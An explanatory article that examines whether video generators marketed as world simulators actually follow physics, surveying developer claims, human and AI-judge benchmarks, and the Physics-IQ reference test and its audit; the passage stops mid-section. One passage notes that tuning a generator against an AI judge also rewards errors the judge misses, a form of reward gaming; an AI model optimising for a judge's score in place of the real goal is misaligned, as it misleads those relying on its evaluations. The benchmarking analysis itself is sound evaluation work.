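# Do video generators sold as world simulators obey physics? The tests and what they show

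## What does it mean to call a video generator a world simulator?

A video generator is a computer model that produces a short clip from a written description, a single picture or a few opening frames. The best known is Sora, which the American company OpenAI first showed in February 2024. An interactive environment model also produces video, but does so step by step, responding as a person or a program presses keys, steers a car or moves a robot arm. Google DeepMind's Genie series works this way. Developers of both kinds say that their systems simulate the world, and they mean more than that the videos look good. Engineers use simulators to train robots or test driving programs before using them in the real world. A generated world can do that job only if objects in it fall, collide, break and stay where they are put much as real objects do.

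"Simulates the world" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another, so the claim must be clarified before anyone can test it.

### How the models work

Raw video is too bulky to model pixel by pixel, so developers first train a network to compress it. According to OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), Sora's network shrinks a video in both space and time, and a matching decoder turns the compressed form back into pixels. The generator works only on the compressed form, which is cut into small blocks that each cover a patch of the picture over a short stretch of time. In Cosmos 3, a family of models from the chip maker NVIDIA, the encoder reduces video by a factor of 4 in time and 32 in both height and width, so one block stands for 4,096 pixel positions (*Cosmos 3*, 2026).

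The network is trained to remove noise from videos. The developers take a compressed clip x and mix it with random noise e to get a·x + b·e, where a and b set how much of the original remains. The network receives this noisy version and a caption, and estimates the clean clip. In the standard form of the method, training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and x, averaged over a very large number of clips and noise levels.

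To make a new clip, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time, until the decoder can turn the result into pixels. If the user supplies one or more opening frames, the software adds them as clean blocks and the network fills in the rest. The network generates all the frames together, not in time order. This let OpenAI use Sora to extend a clip backwards, and it showed three videos that begin differently but reach the same ending.

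OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions for its training videos, and it uses a language model to lengthen users' short prompts. The text may therefore describe much of what happens in a clip before the video model generates anything.

An interactive environment model cannot generate a whole clip at once, because the user's next key press has not happened yet. It has to generate a frame or a short run of frames, take the next input, and continue from its own output. Engineers call a sequence built this way a rollout. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a system that generates rollouts at 24 frames a second. When a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to refer back to what it generated a minute earlier, and it has to repeat this computation several times a second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter consider the task harder than generating an entire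 video, because small errors in early frames feed into later ones. The gradual departure from a coherent or correct world is called drift, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its newest model still drifts.

Such a model also needs to learn what actions do, and ordinary internet video doesn't record anyone's key presses. The start-up Odyssey trained its model on internet video with notes on the events shown, gameplay recordings with timed keyboard and mouse input, and simulated collisions of rigid bodies, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Odyssey-3 генерирует физику в реальном времени* (2026). In NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, an action is a short list of numbers that records how far a camera, a vehicle or a robot's hand moved and turned between one moment of video and the next, and how far the gripper is open. NVIDIA's engineers call actions "causal variables that induce changes in the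 world state". But they compute most of these numbers from the movement that actually took place, so the model is given the arm's motion and has to predict everything else, such as whether the cup tips over when the hand arrives.

### What the developers claim

The world-simulator claim in its present form goes back to OpenAI's February 2024 report on its video generator, Sora. The report's central claim is that making video generators larger is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". Its evidence was a set of clips, in some of which people and objects kept their places in three-dimensional space as the camera moved. Sora could often continue to show a person or an animal correctly after something had hidden it from view. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, a man's bite left a mark in a burger, and a prompt that mentioned Minecraft produced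 a clip that looked like a player moving through the game. OpenAI described this evaluation as qualitative and also listed failures: glass did not shatter properly, food did not always change when someone ate it, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

OpenAI repeated the ambition with its second version. Its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes the model as more physically accurate than earlier systems. OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the date when outside software would lose access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. But a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) said that the research team would continue to work on world simulation for robotics.

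Google DeepMind uses the older term world model, which in machine learning means a model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that such systems let agents (programs that choose actions, such as the software that controls a robot) predict "how an environment will evolve and how their actions will affect it". In *Genie 3*, a workshop abstract on the same model, Ball and Spencer (2025) go further and say that users can "model counterfactuals", meaning they can find out what would have happened if something had been different.

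The successor followed on 27 October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, subtitled "A new generation of world simulation", promises colliding objects, flowing water and "plausible cause-and-effect sequences". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a post reproduced in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) that the model can "simulate photorealistic scenes and real-world physics". Google's Gemini language models interpret the user's instructions and steer the scene, a role that The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* compares to a film director's. This complicates the claim a little, because when one event follows another in Genie 4, the video model may have predicted the consequence or a language model may have specified it.

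The car company Waymo makes the most practical claim. In announcing the Waymo World Model, a version of Genie 3 adapted to driving, it promises "hyper-realistic" simulation of camera and laser-scanner data, including events its cars have hardly ever met, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Its engineers can also change what the car does in a recorded drive, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way. NVIDIA makes the broadest claim. It says Cosmos 3 does the work of video generators, world simulators and robot-control models in one network, and it expects the model to eventually generate training environments for machines that act in the physical world.

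### Good pictures and correct physics

These announcements often conflate visual quality with physical consistency. Visual quality is how sharp, smooth and realistic a video looks, regardless of its physics. Physical consistency is how well the events in the video agree with the physical laws that should govern them. A grainy recording of a pendulum with the right period has poor visual quality but good physical consistency. One of Sora's first demonstration clips had the opposite problem. It showed two pirate ships fighting inside a cup, with flags that fluttered in the same direction and liquid that churned convincingly. DeepLearning.AI's *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* notes that after the camera moved and the rim of the cup left the frame, the rim rose again out of the waves.

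Developers distinguish accurate physics from visual quality when they assess their own systems. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists more accurate physics and sharper realism as separate improvements. For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA had human experts refine a list of yes-or-no questions about each generated video. One group of questions covers physical laws and another covers visual integrity.

Judging physical consistency also assumes that the scene is meant to follow the physics of our world. Google DeepMind's examples for Genie 4 include a landscape made entirely of stained glass and a river of pink satin that ripples through a meadow. Users may love either scene, but nobody could say how fast the satin should flow. A model sold for both film-making and robot training has to produce impossible worlds on request and also follow real physics when an engineer needs it to.

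### Three readings of the claim

The weakest reading of "world simulator", the appearance reading, is that the model produces clips that look like real footage. Researchers can easily test this by showing people real and generated clips and asking which is which, or by having them rate how natural the motion seems. Success is an achievement and may be all that a film-maker wants.

Under the stricter forecasting reading, a model given the start of a scene should continue it with the events that would really follow. Where several outcomes are possible, it should produce each about as often as it really occurs. In symbols, the model's distribution q(future | start) should match the real one, p(future | start). Suppose a ball is rolling near the edge of a table. A single picture doesn't show how fast it is rolling, so a good model should produce a range of continuations, including some where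 the ball stops short and others where it falls off. Several opening frames do show the speed, so the continuations should then be almost the same. To test this, researchers need recordings of what happened after the same start. One recording is enough to show that an outcome is possible, but checking the frequencies requires many repetitions of the event and many samples from the model.

OpenAI's launch text for *Sora 2* called earlier video models "overoptimistic" and gave the example of a missed basketball shot, where the ball might jump to the hoop anyway because the prompt had asked for a basket. Any viewer can spot a ball that jumps. But if a later model removed the jump and showed every shot going in, each clip would pass for real footage, and a coach who used the model to estimate a player's chances would conclude that nobody misses. OpenAI likewise said a useful simulator must be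 able to model failure.

The intervention reading, the strongest, requires the model to predict correctly what an action would change. Action-consistency means that q(future | start, action) matches what would happen if somebody carried out that action from that start. A model can forecast well without it. For example, drivers in ordinary road footage mostly brake because something is in front of them, so a model that had learned only what tends to go with braking might respond to a brake command by putting an obstacle on the road. That would be a reasonable forecast of road footage but useless for predicting what would happen if the car braked now.

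The ball shows how much the readings can differ. If it rolls off a tabletop 75 centimetres high at 1 metre per second, it reaches the floor after √(2h/g), about 0.39 seconds, and lands about 39 centimetres out. At 2 metres per second it falls for the same time but lands 78 centimetres out. A model might accept the commands "push gently" and "push hard" but produce the same clip of the slower ball for both. The picture is sharp, the shadow is in the right place and the fall obeys Newton's laws, so a viewer who doesn't know which command was given would see nothing wrong. The error only appears when someone compares the two clips. A robot that practised in this simulated world would learn that the strength of a push makes no difference.

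Evidence for the intervention reading is therefore the hardest to get. Researchers have to start from the same situation, apply different actions and know the true result of each. They can do this with a robot in a laboratory or with a conventional physics program that they can reset at will, but a log of a past drive contains only the action the driver took. Waymo, for example, offers its model for "what if" questions about routes the car never drove. Its announcement says that the picture stays realistic and consistent on those routes, whereas methods that reconstruct a scene from recorded images break down visually. This is evidence for the appearance reading, but it leaves open whether the other cars would have reacted as they do in the simulation.

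### Why training on video might teach physics

The training procedure includes no explicit rules about gravity or mass. The network scores well when its repaired video resembles the original, so physical consistency improves the score only as far as it improves that resemblance. The size of this effect depends on the scene. A ball 40 pixels across covers about 0.14 per cent of a 1280 by 720 pixel picture. If the network puts the ball slightly too high during its fall, the total error hardly changes, while a mistake in the texture of the wall behind it affects much of the frame.

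When the developers add only a little noise to a clip, the ball's position is still visible, and the network can copy it without having learned how balls fall. It has to supply the motion itself only when the noise is heavy. Training also rewards the network for faithfully reproducing the cartoons, slow motion, cuts and special effects in internet video.

The developers reply that models learn physics as they are scaled up, even without having it built in. OpenAI said it had built no assumptions about objects or three-dimensional space into Sora, and called the model's simulation abilities "purely phenomena of scale". In 2025 OpenAI again credited more training computation for object permanence, the continued existence of things while out of sight. Parker-Holder and Fruchter make a similar claim about Genie 3. They note that other methods get a stable scene from an explicit three-dimensional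 model, whereas Genie 3's consistency is an "emergent capability".

The argument for this is sensible. A misplaced ball adds slightly to the training error, and once a network predicts walls and lighting well, more of the remaining error comes from how things move. Across millions of clips of falling objects, predicting the frames from a general rule of falling also requires storing far less information than memorizing each fall. A larger network trained on more data should therefore come closer to the rule.

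The announcements offer little evidence, though. OpenAI compared samples generated from the same starting noise at successive stages of training and found that their quality improved markedly with more computation. It published no corresponding measurement of physical consistency, so the comparison cannot show that physics improved at the same rate as image quality. Some developers no longer rely on found footage alone. Odyssey added simulated rigid-body collisions to its training data, and NVIDIA made a synthetic set of physical-interaction scenes for Cosmos 3. A believer in scale can count these additions as more data of a useful kind, but they also suggest that neither company expected internet video alone to supply enough physics.

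## Can human raters or AI judges score the physics of a video?

Most of the published evidence on physical consistency comes from tests in which researchers write prompts that call for a physical event, run each prompt through several video generators, and have a person or an AI judge assess the clips. The AI judge is a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures or video) that scores each clip or answers questions about it. This method requires neither a recording of the real event nor an equation for it, so it works as well for a backflip as for a falling ball, but the results depend on what the judge notices.

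### From a prompt to a score

A prompt for testing physics should set up an event without revealing how it ends. *Towards World Simulator* (Meng, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced PhyGenBench, a benchmark of 160 such prompts. Each illustrates one of 27 physical laws from mechanics, optics, heat and the properties of materials. In a prompt about buoyancy, someone gently places a piece of iron on the water in a tank, and the generator has to show it sinking. Three people gave each clip up to three points for matching the prompt and up to three for showing the right phenomenon.

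Testing one law per prompt keeps the scoring simple, but generators don't always produce the event in the prompt. If a stone that should start on the surface of a pool drops in from a height instead, gravity matters more than buoyancy. In *VideoPhy-2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) raise this objection and take their rules from the finished clips. They chose 197 actions, mostly sports and other physical activities, and had a language model write 20 prompts for each. An AI model then described each clip and listed three rules it should obey, for example that a tennis ball should follow a parabola. Raters marked each rule as followed, broken or impossible to tell, and scored the physics as a whole from 1 to 5. They didn't see the prompt for these scores, so a clip of the wrong event could still earn full marks for physics. In a separate task, raters scored how well the clip matched its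 prompt. A clip passed if it averaged about 4 or more on both.

Other benchmarks replace the scale with yes-or-no questions. *WorldModelBench* (2025) covers instruction following, physical adherence and common sense, according to the summary in *AxE* (2026), a later benchmark for world models. The 65 raters for *WorldModelBench* judged clips from 350 prompts, scoring each clip 0 or 1 on five physical laws. For *PhyWorldBench* (2025), Gu, Liu and colleagues had annotators write in advance, for each of 1,050 prompts, which objects must appear, what must happen to them and what physical consequences would be visible. A clip passes on physics only if all the listed consequences occur. Gu and colleagues ran the prompts through 12 generators, and three raters voted on each of the 12,600 clips.

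In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) criticize WorldModelBench because its 0-or-1 scoring treats a slightly bent trajectory and a ball that flies upward as the same failure. They add that newer generators easily reach full marks on it. They returned to a five-point scale but scored each of 13 laws separately. A single score for "fluids" could hide the error when poured water flows convincingly but shrinks in volume. Two to four laws apply to each clip, and raters also score how well the clip matches the prompt, whether events come in a plausible order and whether objects persist.

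The table gives the human ratings from the four benchmarks that used a graded scale or a strict pass mark.

| Benchmark | What the score means | Generators | Best | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyGenBench, Meng and colleagues | average physics rating, from 0 to 1 | 8 | 0.48 (Gen-3) | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| VideoPhy-2, Bansal and colleagues | clips that pass on prompt and physics | 7 | 32.6% (Wan 2.1) | 23.3% | 10.5% |
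| PhyWorldBench, Gu and colleagues | clips that pass on prompt and physics | 12 | 26.2% (Pika 2.0) | 18% | 6.2% |
| PhyGround, Lin and colleagues | average of general and physics ratings, from 1 to 5 | 8 | 3.28 (Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.2) | 2.80 | 2.56 |

No generator comes close to full marks, but the pass rates make the physics look worse than it is, because a clip also fails if it shows the wrong event. Pika 2.0 matched the prompt in 52.1 per cent of its clips, and both matched the prompt and got the physics right in 26.2 per cent. The physics was therefore right in about half of the clips that showed the requested event. Bansal and colleagues chose not to report this ratio for their own benchmark, because a generator that matched only one prompt in a thousand would score 100 per cent if the physics in that one clip was right.

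Scores also depend heavily on how strict the test is. Wan 2.1, a freely available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, passes 32.6 per cent of the time in VideoPhy-2 and 18.9 per cent in PhyWorldBench. It drops to 21.9 per cent on VideoPhy-2's "hard" subset, but Bansal and colleagues built that subset from the 60 actions on which another generator, CogVideoX-5B, had never passed. The first version of Sora scored 23.3 per cent on the full VideoPhy-2 set, but it was tested on only 60 clips, so sampling error alone is about 11 percentage points either way. Of the four benchmarks, only PhyGround covers generators as recent as Google's Veo 3.1.

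PhyGround also differs in stating the expected outcome in the prompt. "A ball rolls across a table" becomes a prompt in which the ball reaches the edge and falls off. Lin and colleagues do this because a ball on a table may also stop short, and a rater cannot mark down a clip for an outcome that physics allows. The change makes scoring fairer, but the prompt now supplies part of the prediction. When Gu and colleagues added the physical consequences to the prompt, all seven openly available generators passed more often; CogVideoX-1.5, for example, rose from 12.3 to 17.7 per cent. The leading generators' 3.28 out of 5 in PhyGround was therefore achieved with the outcome already described in the prompt.

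### Prompts that ask for impossible physics

A generator can pass many of these tests without having learned a physical law. Videos of wine in glasses almost always show the wine staying at the bottom, so a generator that reproduces familiar footage will put it there too. To distinguish reproducing footage from applying a law, Gu and colleagues included prompts that break physics on purpose, such as one that reverses gravity for the wine in a glass on a table. Reproducing familiar footage fails here, because the generator has to change one regularity and keep the rest of the scene coherent.

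Kling 1.6, a Chinese generator, did best on these impossible prompts, passing 4.2 per cent. Three generators passed none. Pika 2.0 passed 1.1 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent of the prompts on basic physics. For the wine prompt, the generator produced a still picture of an ordinary glass. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models imitate their training data rather than understand physics.

The low scores alone don't prove this. A generator that had learned gravity so well that it ignored prompts to break it would also fail. But that generator would do very well on ordinary physics, and none of the 12 did. A more serious problem is that even the best generator on the impossible prompts, Pika 2.0, showed the requested objects and event only 22.8 per cent of the time. Many of the failures were therefore failures to follow an odd instruction, and are little evidence of what the model has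 learned about gravity.

The still picture was part of a wider pattern. Gu and colleagues checked 600 failed clips, 50 from each generator, for ones where the expected motion was missing or almost missing. The better-looking generators had more of these. Pika 2.0 froze the scene in 34 per cent of its failures, and the much cruder LTX-Video in 4 per cent. The generators also did worse on abrupt events, such as a glass shattering on the floor. They got the visible change right 22.1 per cent of the time, against 42.1 per cent for gentler versions of the same prompts. Pika 2.0 got 30 per cent of the abrupt changes right and 75 per cent of the gentler ones. A frozen clip breaks no law of motion, so a rater who looks only for violations will pass it.

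### Why a high VBench score says little about physics

Frozen scenes would be even harder to catch with VBench, a widely used benchmark for general video quality. Meng and colleagues describe it as measuring such things as how smoothly objects move and how steady the background stays, and Lin and colleagues class its measures as tests of visual fidelity. But a ball that falls at constant speed instead of accelerating still moves smoothly, and a frozen scene has a perfectly steady background.

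Meng and colleagues saw this happen with two other automatic scorers, VideoScore and DEVIL. Both accepted a clip in which an egg hit a rock and bounced like rubber, because the motion was smooth and consistent. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a benchmark that treats generators as predictors of future events, criticizes standard quality metrics for the same reason.

Bansal and colleagues compared human ratings of physics with an automatic score for how attractive the picture is and found a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For a measure of motion quality, the correlation was 0.002. These are not VBench's own scores, but they measure similar properties. How well a clip looks or moves barely predicts whether raters will find its physics believable. Improving the picture doesn't seem to fix the physics either. Meng and colleagues tried a method for enhancing general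 video quality and saw no gain in physical commonsense.

### How far human raters agree

Two people who watch the same clip often disagree about its physics. Bansal and colleagues report agreement of 75 to 80 per cent. Lin and colleagues measured agreement slightly differently, using pairs of clips made from the same prompt. Excluding ties, two raters gave the same clip the higher physics score 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The comparable figure for WorldModelBench is 70 per cent.

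Raters also agree less about a video's physics than about what it shows. In a smaller study, Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Question Scene Graph*, had three students rate each of 50 clips. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.59 for whether the right objects were present, 0.64 for the actions and 0.54 for the physics. Ratings varied most for clips that clearly broke the laws of physics, apparently because raters could see that something was wrong but couldn't decide how bad it was.

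Averaging over many people removes much of this noise. Lin and colleagues recruited 459 raters, kept the 352 who passed their quality checks, and repeatedly divided these into random halves. The two halves ranked the eight generators almost identically on physics, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. With only 20 raters, covering far fewer clips, a generator's score typically moved by 0.20 points. That is more than the 0.18-point gap between the joint leaders and third place, so a small study could easily get the order wrong.

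Agreement between raters shows only that they see the same things. If a glass falls slightly too slowly and nobody notices, both halves of the raters will give the video the same high score.

### How accurate AI judges are

Human rating is slow and costs money. Bansal and colleagues paid about $2,600 to have people score seven generators, and a company would have to pay again to test each new version of its model. Most benchmarks therefore come with an AI judge.

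Pothiraj and colleagues provide the most direct check of such judges. Their method, PQSG, has a vision-language model turn each prompt into a set of linked yes-or-no questions. For a prompt in which a mechanical grabber drops a tennis ball onto a pillow, it might ask whether there is a ball, whether the grabber releases it, and whether the pillow visibly gives way on impact. If there is no ball, the later questions automatically count as "no", so the judge doesn't have to assess the fall of a missing object. Pothiraj and colleagues compared two AI judges' answers with human answers to 444 of these questions about 30 clips.

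| Judge | Object questions | Action questions | Physics questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.4% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.6% | 59.5% | 61.5% |

Random yes-or-no guesses would be right half the time. Pothiraj and colleagues say the judges handle objects and high-level actions well, but their own figures support this only for objects.

When the AI judge is wrong, it tends to accept a clip that breaks physics. In one clip, a sheet of burning paper shoots smoke out sideways like a flare. The judge reported that the smoke was rising with a slight sideways drift, which is what smoke usually does. Generators have a similar weakness. If the generator and the judge have both learned mainly from ordinary footage, the judge may report the normal event exactly where the generator has failed to produce it.

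Gu and colleagues found something similar when they measured how often a judge gives a higher score to a clip that people passed than to one they failed. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Four general-purpose models reached 72 to 75 per cent on whether a clip matched its prompt, but only 60 to 62 per cent on physics. The researchers then added a warning that the clip came from a video generator and might contain errors, and asked the judge to describe the scene before answering. The physics result for the best model, OpenAI's o1, rose from 61.6 to 75.1 per cent, mostly because of the warning. Gu and colleagues suspect that models trained mainly on real video tend to produce explanations for why any clip makes sense. Even with the warning, judges tended to overrate attractive clips and to give firm verdicts where human raters were unsure.

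AI judges can also be too harsh. Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on a clip of a teapot turning in front of a mirror. People rated the reflection 4.7 out of 5, while Gemini rated it 1 for supposedly breaking the laws of reflection. Across clips of fluids, Gemini's average score was 1.86, against 3.57 from people. When the researchers added a short checklist of things to look for, Gemini's average rose to 3.29. That 1.43-point change is larger than the 0.94-point gap between the best and worst of the eight generators on fluids, so an AI judge's score means little without the exact prompt used.

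### Whether finer questions or trained judges solve the problem

A judge who misses a violation scores the clip as physically correct. If the judge leans towards "yes", these misses inflate the score. They should also become more common as generators improve, because the remaining mistakes will be smaller. Developers have begun to use the judges for training as well as testing. WorldModelBench reports that tuning a generator to score higher with its judge improved the generator's world modelling. That may well be true, but the same tuning also rewards errors that the judge can't detect.

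Benchmark designers have responded in two ways. One is to ask narrower questions. Pothiraj and colleagues tested this by comparing scores built from their detailed questions with people's overall ratings of the same clips. The correlation was 0.80 when people answered the questions, and 0.68 when people gave one score each for objects, actions and physics. With an AI judge, the two figures were 0.48 and 0.40. Detailed questions helped in both cases, but since they worked well when people answered them, most of the AI judge's shortfall came from its answers.

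The other approach is to train a judge on human ratings. *VideoPhy* (2024), the forerunner of VideoPhy-2, introduced a judge that beat a general-purpose Gemini model by 15 points on physics. For VideoPhy-2, Bansal and colleagues trained a successor on about 50,000 human judgments. Its physics scores correlate with people's at 0.37, against 0.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is a large improvement, but its scores still account for only about 14 per cent of the variation in the human scores. It classifies 79.1 per cent of clips correctly as passing or failing, but high accuracy is easier to reach because most clips fail. The older VideoPhy judge reached 75.6 per cent while recognising hardly any of the clips that passed.

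Lin and colleagues report the most impressive figure for a trained judge. On clips from Veo 3.1, which they had kept out of the training data, the scores of their PhyJudge-9B differed from people's by 3.3 per cent, compared with 16.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But this figure compares averages. For each law, it is |J − H| / H, where J is the judge's mean score over all the clips and H is the human mean. A judge that gave every clip the human average would have an error of zero and would never detect a violation. PhyJudge-9B may be good for estimating a generator's overall performance, but this figure is not evidence that its verdict on any single clip can be trusted.

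Trained or specially designed judges may also work poorly outside the benchmark they were built for. Meng and colleagues built one for PhyGenBench that checks single frames for the key event, then the order of events, and finally how natural the whole clip looks. On their own benchmark, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human ratings. When Pothiraj and colleagues later tried it on clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1, the correlation was 0.26. The comparison is a little unfair because the prompts were of a different kind and the raters were scoring the clip as a whole. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked only to rate the same clips from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.36.

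Most AI judges receive only some of a video's frames, a problem neither reply addresses. The ball in the earlier tabletop example falls for 0.39 seconds. PhyJudge-9B receives four frames a second, so it gets one or two frames of the fall. Gu and colleagues gave their judges eight frames spread over the whole clip, so in a five-second video the entire fall could happen between two of them. With so few frames, a judge can detect that the ball moved from the table to the floor, but not whether it accelerated correctly on the way down.

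Human raters see every frame, but they judge distance and time by eye. If the ball took 0.45 seconds to fall instead of 0.39, it would be falling under about three quarters of the earth's gravity, and probably few raters would mark the video down.

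## What does comparison with real recordings add?

In a reference-based test, researchers film an event, give a video generator the beginning, and compare its continuation with what really happened. Such a test would detect the slow ball. At 30 frames a second, a real ball would reach the floor about two frames before a generated one that took 0.45 seconds, and software can measure that difference even when people can't see it. The result doesn't depend on people judging whether the motion looks right, and it bears directly on whether video generators can forecast events, which is one reading of the claim that they simulate the world.

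The best-known test of this kind is Physics-IQ, which Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), working at Google DeepMind, introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*

### How Physics-IQ works

Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 events involving solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. They staged each event twice under the same conditions and recorded it with three fixed cameras, at the left, centre and right, which gave them 396 videos of eight seconds each. A generator that accepts video receives up to three seconds of the opening, and one that accepts only a picture receives the last frame of that opening. Most also get a caption that describes the scene without revealing the outcome. The generator then produces the next five seconds.

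The researchers chose the handover frame by hand. In a domino scene, that frame shows the first domino tipped but not yet touching the second. The researchers also deliberately made some events unusual, for example by placing a rubber duck in the middle of the row. The duck stops the chain, so a generator that only reproduced familiar domino footage would show too many dominoes falling.

To compare two videos, the software marks every pixel whose brightness changes noticeably from frame to frame. This gives a motion map for the real video, R, and one for the generated video, G. The basic measure is the overlap |R ∩ G| / |R ∪ G|, the number of pixels with motion in both videos divided by the number with motion in either. This measure is severe enough that if each video has motion in 1,000 pixels and they share 500 of these, the overlap is only 500/1,500, or one third.

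Physics-IQ calculates this overlap in three ways. The first covers the whole clip and shows whether motion happened in the right places. The second compares the clips frame by frame and shows whether the timing was right as well. The third weights each place by how much motion occurred there, which distinguishes a pendulum that keeps crossing a spot from a ball that rolls past once. Physics-IQ also measures the average squared difference between pixel values, which picks up errors such as an object that changes colour.

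Even two real takes of the same event don't match exactly, because friction and small differences in the starting position change the motion. The average overlap between the two takes was 0.678 for where motion occurred, 0.535 for where and when it occurred, and 0.577 for where and how much occurred. Motamed and colleagues used these figures as the ceiling, so a generator scores 100 if its videos resemble the first take as closely as the second take does.

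These comparisons don't test a physical law directly. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* that Physics-IQ measures similarity to a reference video, so it is sensitive to the quality of that video. Motamed and colleagues also call their measures proxies.

### The first scores

The best of the first eight entries, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 out of 100 when given several opening frames and 20.3 when given one. Google's Lumiere scored 23.0 and 19.0 in the same two conditions. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8, and the first Sora came last with 10.0.

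Extra frames show how fast things are moving, which probably explains much of their advantage. The ceiling is therefore an unfair standard for generators that start from a single picture, because things in both real takes start at nearly the same speeds, which the picture doesn't show.

Sora scored low partly because it often cut to another shot even though the prompt asked for a static camera, and a cut registers as motion almost everywhere in the picture. Motamed and colleagues expected its score to improve substantially if a later version kept the camera still.

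They also tested visual realism by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each event and asking which was generated. Gemini identified Lumiere's multi-frame videos 86.9 per cent of the time but Sora's only 55.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Sora was the most realistic generator by this measure, but it had the lowest physics score. Across all eight entries, the correlation between realism and physics was −0.46, but with so few entries a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.25). The result shows that a realistic generator can score badly on physics, but not that realism and physics are unrelated in general.

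*RigidBench* supports the finding with a different kind of reference, a physics simulation inside photorealistic scenes that gives the exact path of every object. Among seven leading generators, those that best predicted how objects moved often had the worst scores for perceptual quality.

### What the audit found

Mistakes in Physics-IQ mattered more once developers began to report their scores and train towards them. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), who include two of the original authors as advisers, checked the 198 videos used for scoring and found unclear captions for 69 and irrelevant motion in 59. They published a corrected version of the test, *Physics-IQ Verified*.

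Some captions were wrong or left out information the generator needed. One described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, without indicating the ball's speed. In one generated video the ball stopped before reaching the duck, which was consistent with the caption. The new caption describes the ball rolling straight out and hitting the duck. This removes the ambiguity, but it also specifies the collision in advance.

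The irrelevant motion came mostly from equipment. When a mechanical grabber dropped an object, the grabber's motion counted as part of the event and sometimes exceeded the motion from the fall. Rädsch and colleagues froze the regions with irrelevant motion in the real videos, and froze the whole picture once the physical event was over.

They changed the scoring too. The original score averages each measure over the whole set before dividing by the ceiling, and subtracts the pixel error as a raw number. That error was so small that it cost even Sora, which had the largest, less than 3 points. The new score treats each video separately:

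score = ¼ [min(1, P/P₂) + min(1, T/T₂) + min(1, A/A₂) + min(1, E₂/E)]

P is the overlap for place, T for place and time, and A for amount of motion. E is the pixel error, and the subscript 2 marks the value for the second real take. No measure can now contribute more than a quarter, and researchers can see which events a generator got wrong.

Rädsch and colleagues ran six generators under both versions, giving each a single picture and a caption. The scores are averages of four runs.

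| Generator | Original Physics-IQ | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. Just cleaning the real videos lowered its original score from 35.4 to 31.1, so some of its lead had come from motion unrelated to the physics. Sora 2 gained the most, and nearly all of its gain came from the new captions. With those captions, it scored 25.3 on the original recordings under the original scoring formula, twice its earlier score, largely because the camera moved less. The new scoring formula didn't change the order of the generators.

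In the audit, Sora 2's score with the original captions and scoring fell from 42.8 in October 2025 to 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run, but the April runs varied by less than a point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The pixel error rose more than eightfold over the same period. A change in how the service handled the camera would explain this better than a sudden drop in physical accuracy, though Rädsch and colleagues don't identify the cause. Because scores for a commercial generator can shift this much, they are hard to interpret without the date of the test.

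### The best scores of 2026

The highest score Rädsch and colleagues knew of on the original scale was 62.6, which Yuan and colleagues reported for their own method of steering a generator with a separate predictive model. On the Verified scale, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports 43.6 when generation starts from a single picture and 45.1 when it starts from opening frames. Both figures also come from the method's developers, who added it to existing generators. The 43.6 depended on an expanded prompt, and the same model scored 36.0 with the ordinary one.

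NVIDIA says that Cosmos 3 leads the Physics-IQ leaderboard but gives no score in its announcement. According to Rädsch and colleagues, the official entry used prompts that another tool had rewritten. They scored the smaller Cosmos 3 model at 29.1, which is a better guide to how it compares with the other five generators because they tested all six the same way.

Generators have made real progress since the first score of 29.5, but the top scores increasingly come from a generator combined with a prompt writer and a procedure for choosing among its videos. *GEOPHYS* (2026), for example, describes a method that generates 16 continuations of each event and picks the one that looks most physically plausible. It also reports, as an upper limit, the score of an "oracle" that has access to the real recording and picks the closest match. If an event has two possible outcomes, 16 attempts will usually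 include the right one, even if the generator produces the two outcomes in badly wrong proportions.

### When more than one outcome is correct

Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that a reference-based test can fail a physically valid video. For example, a pencil balanced on its point may fall to the left or to the right when released. If it fell left in the recording, a generated video that shows it falling right at exactly the correct speed scores near zero on all three overlaps, because the two falls share only a few pixels around the point.

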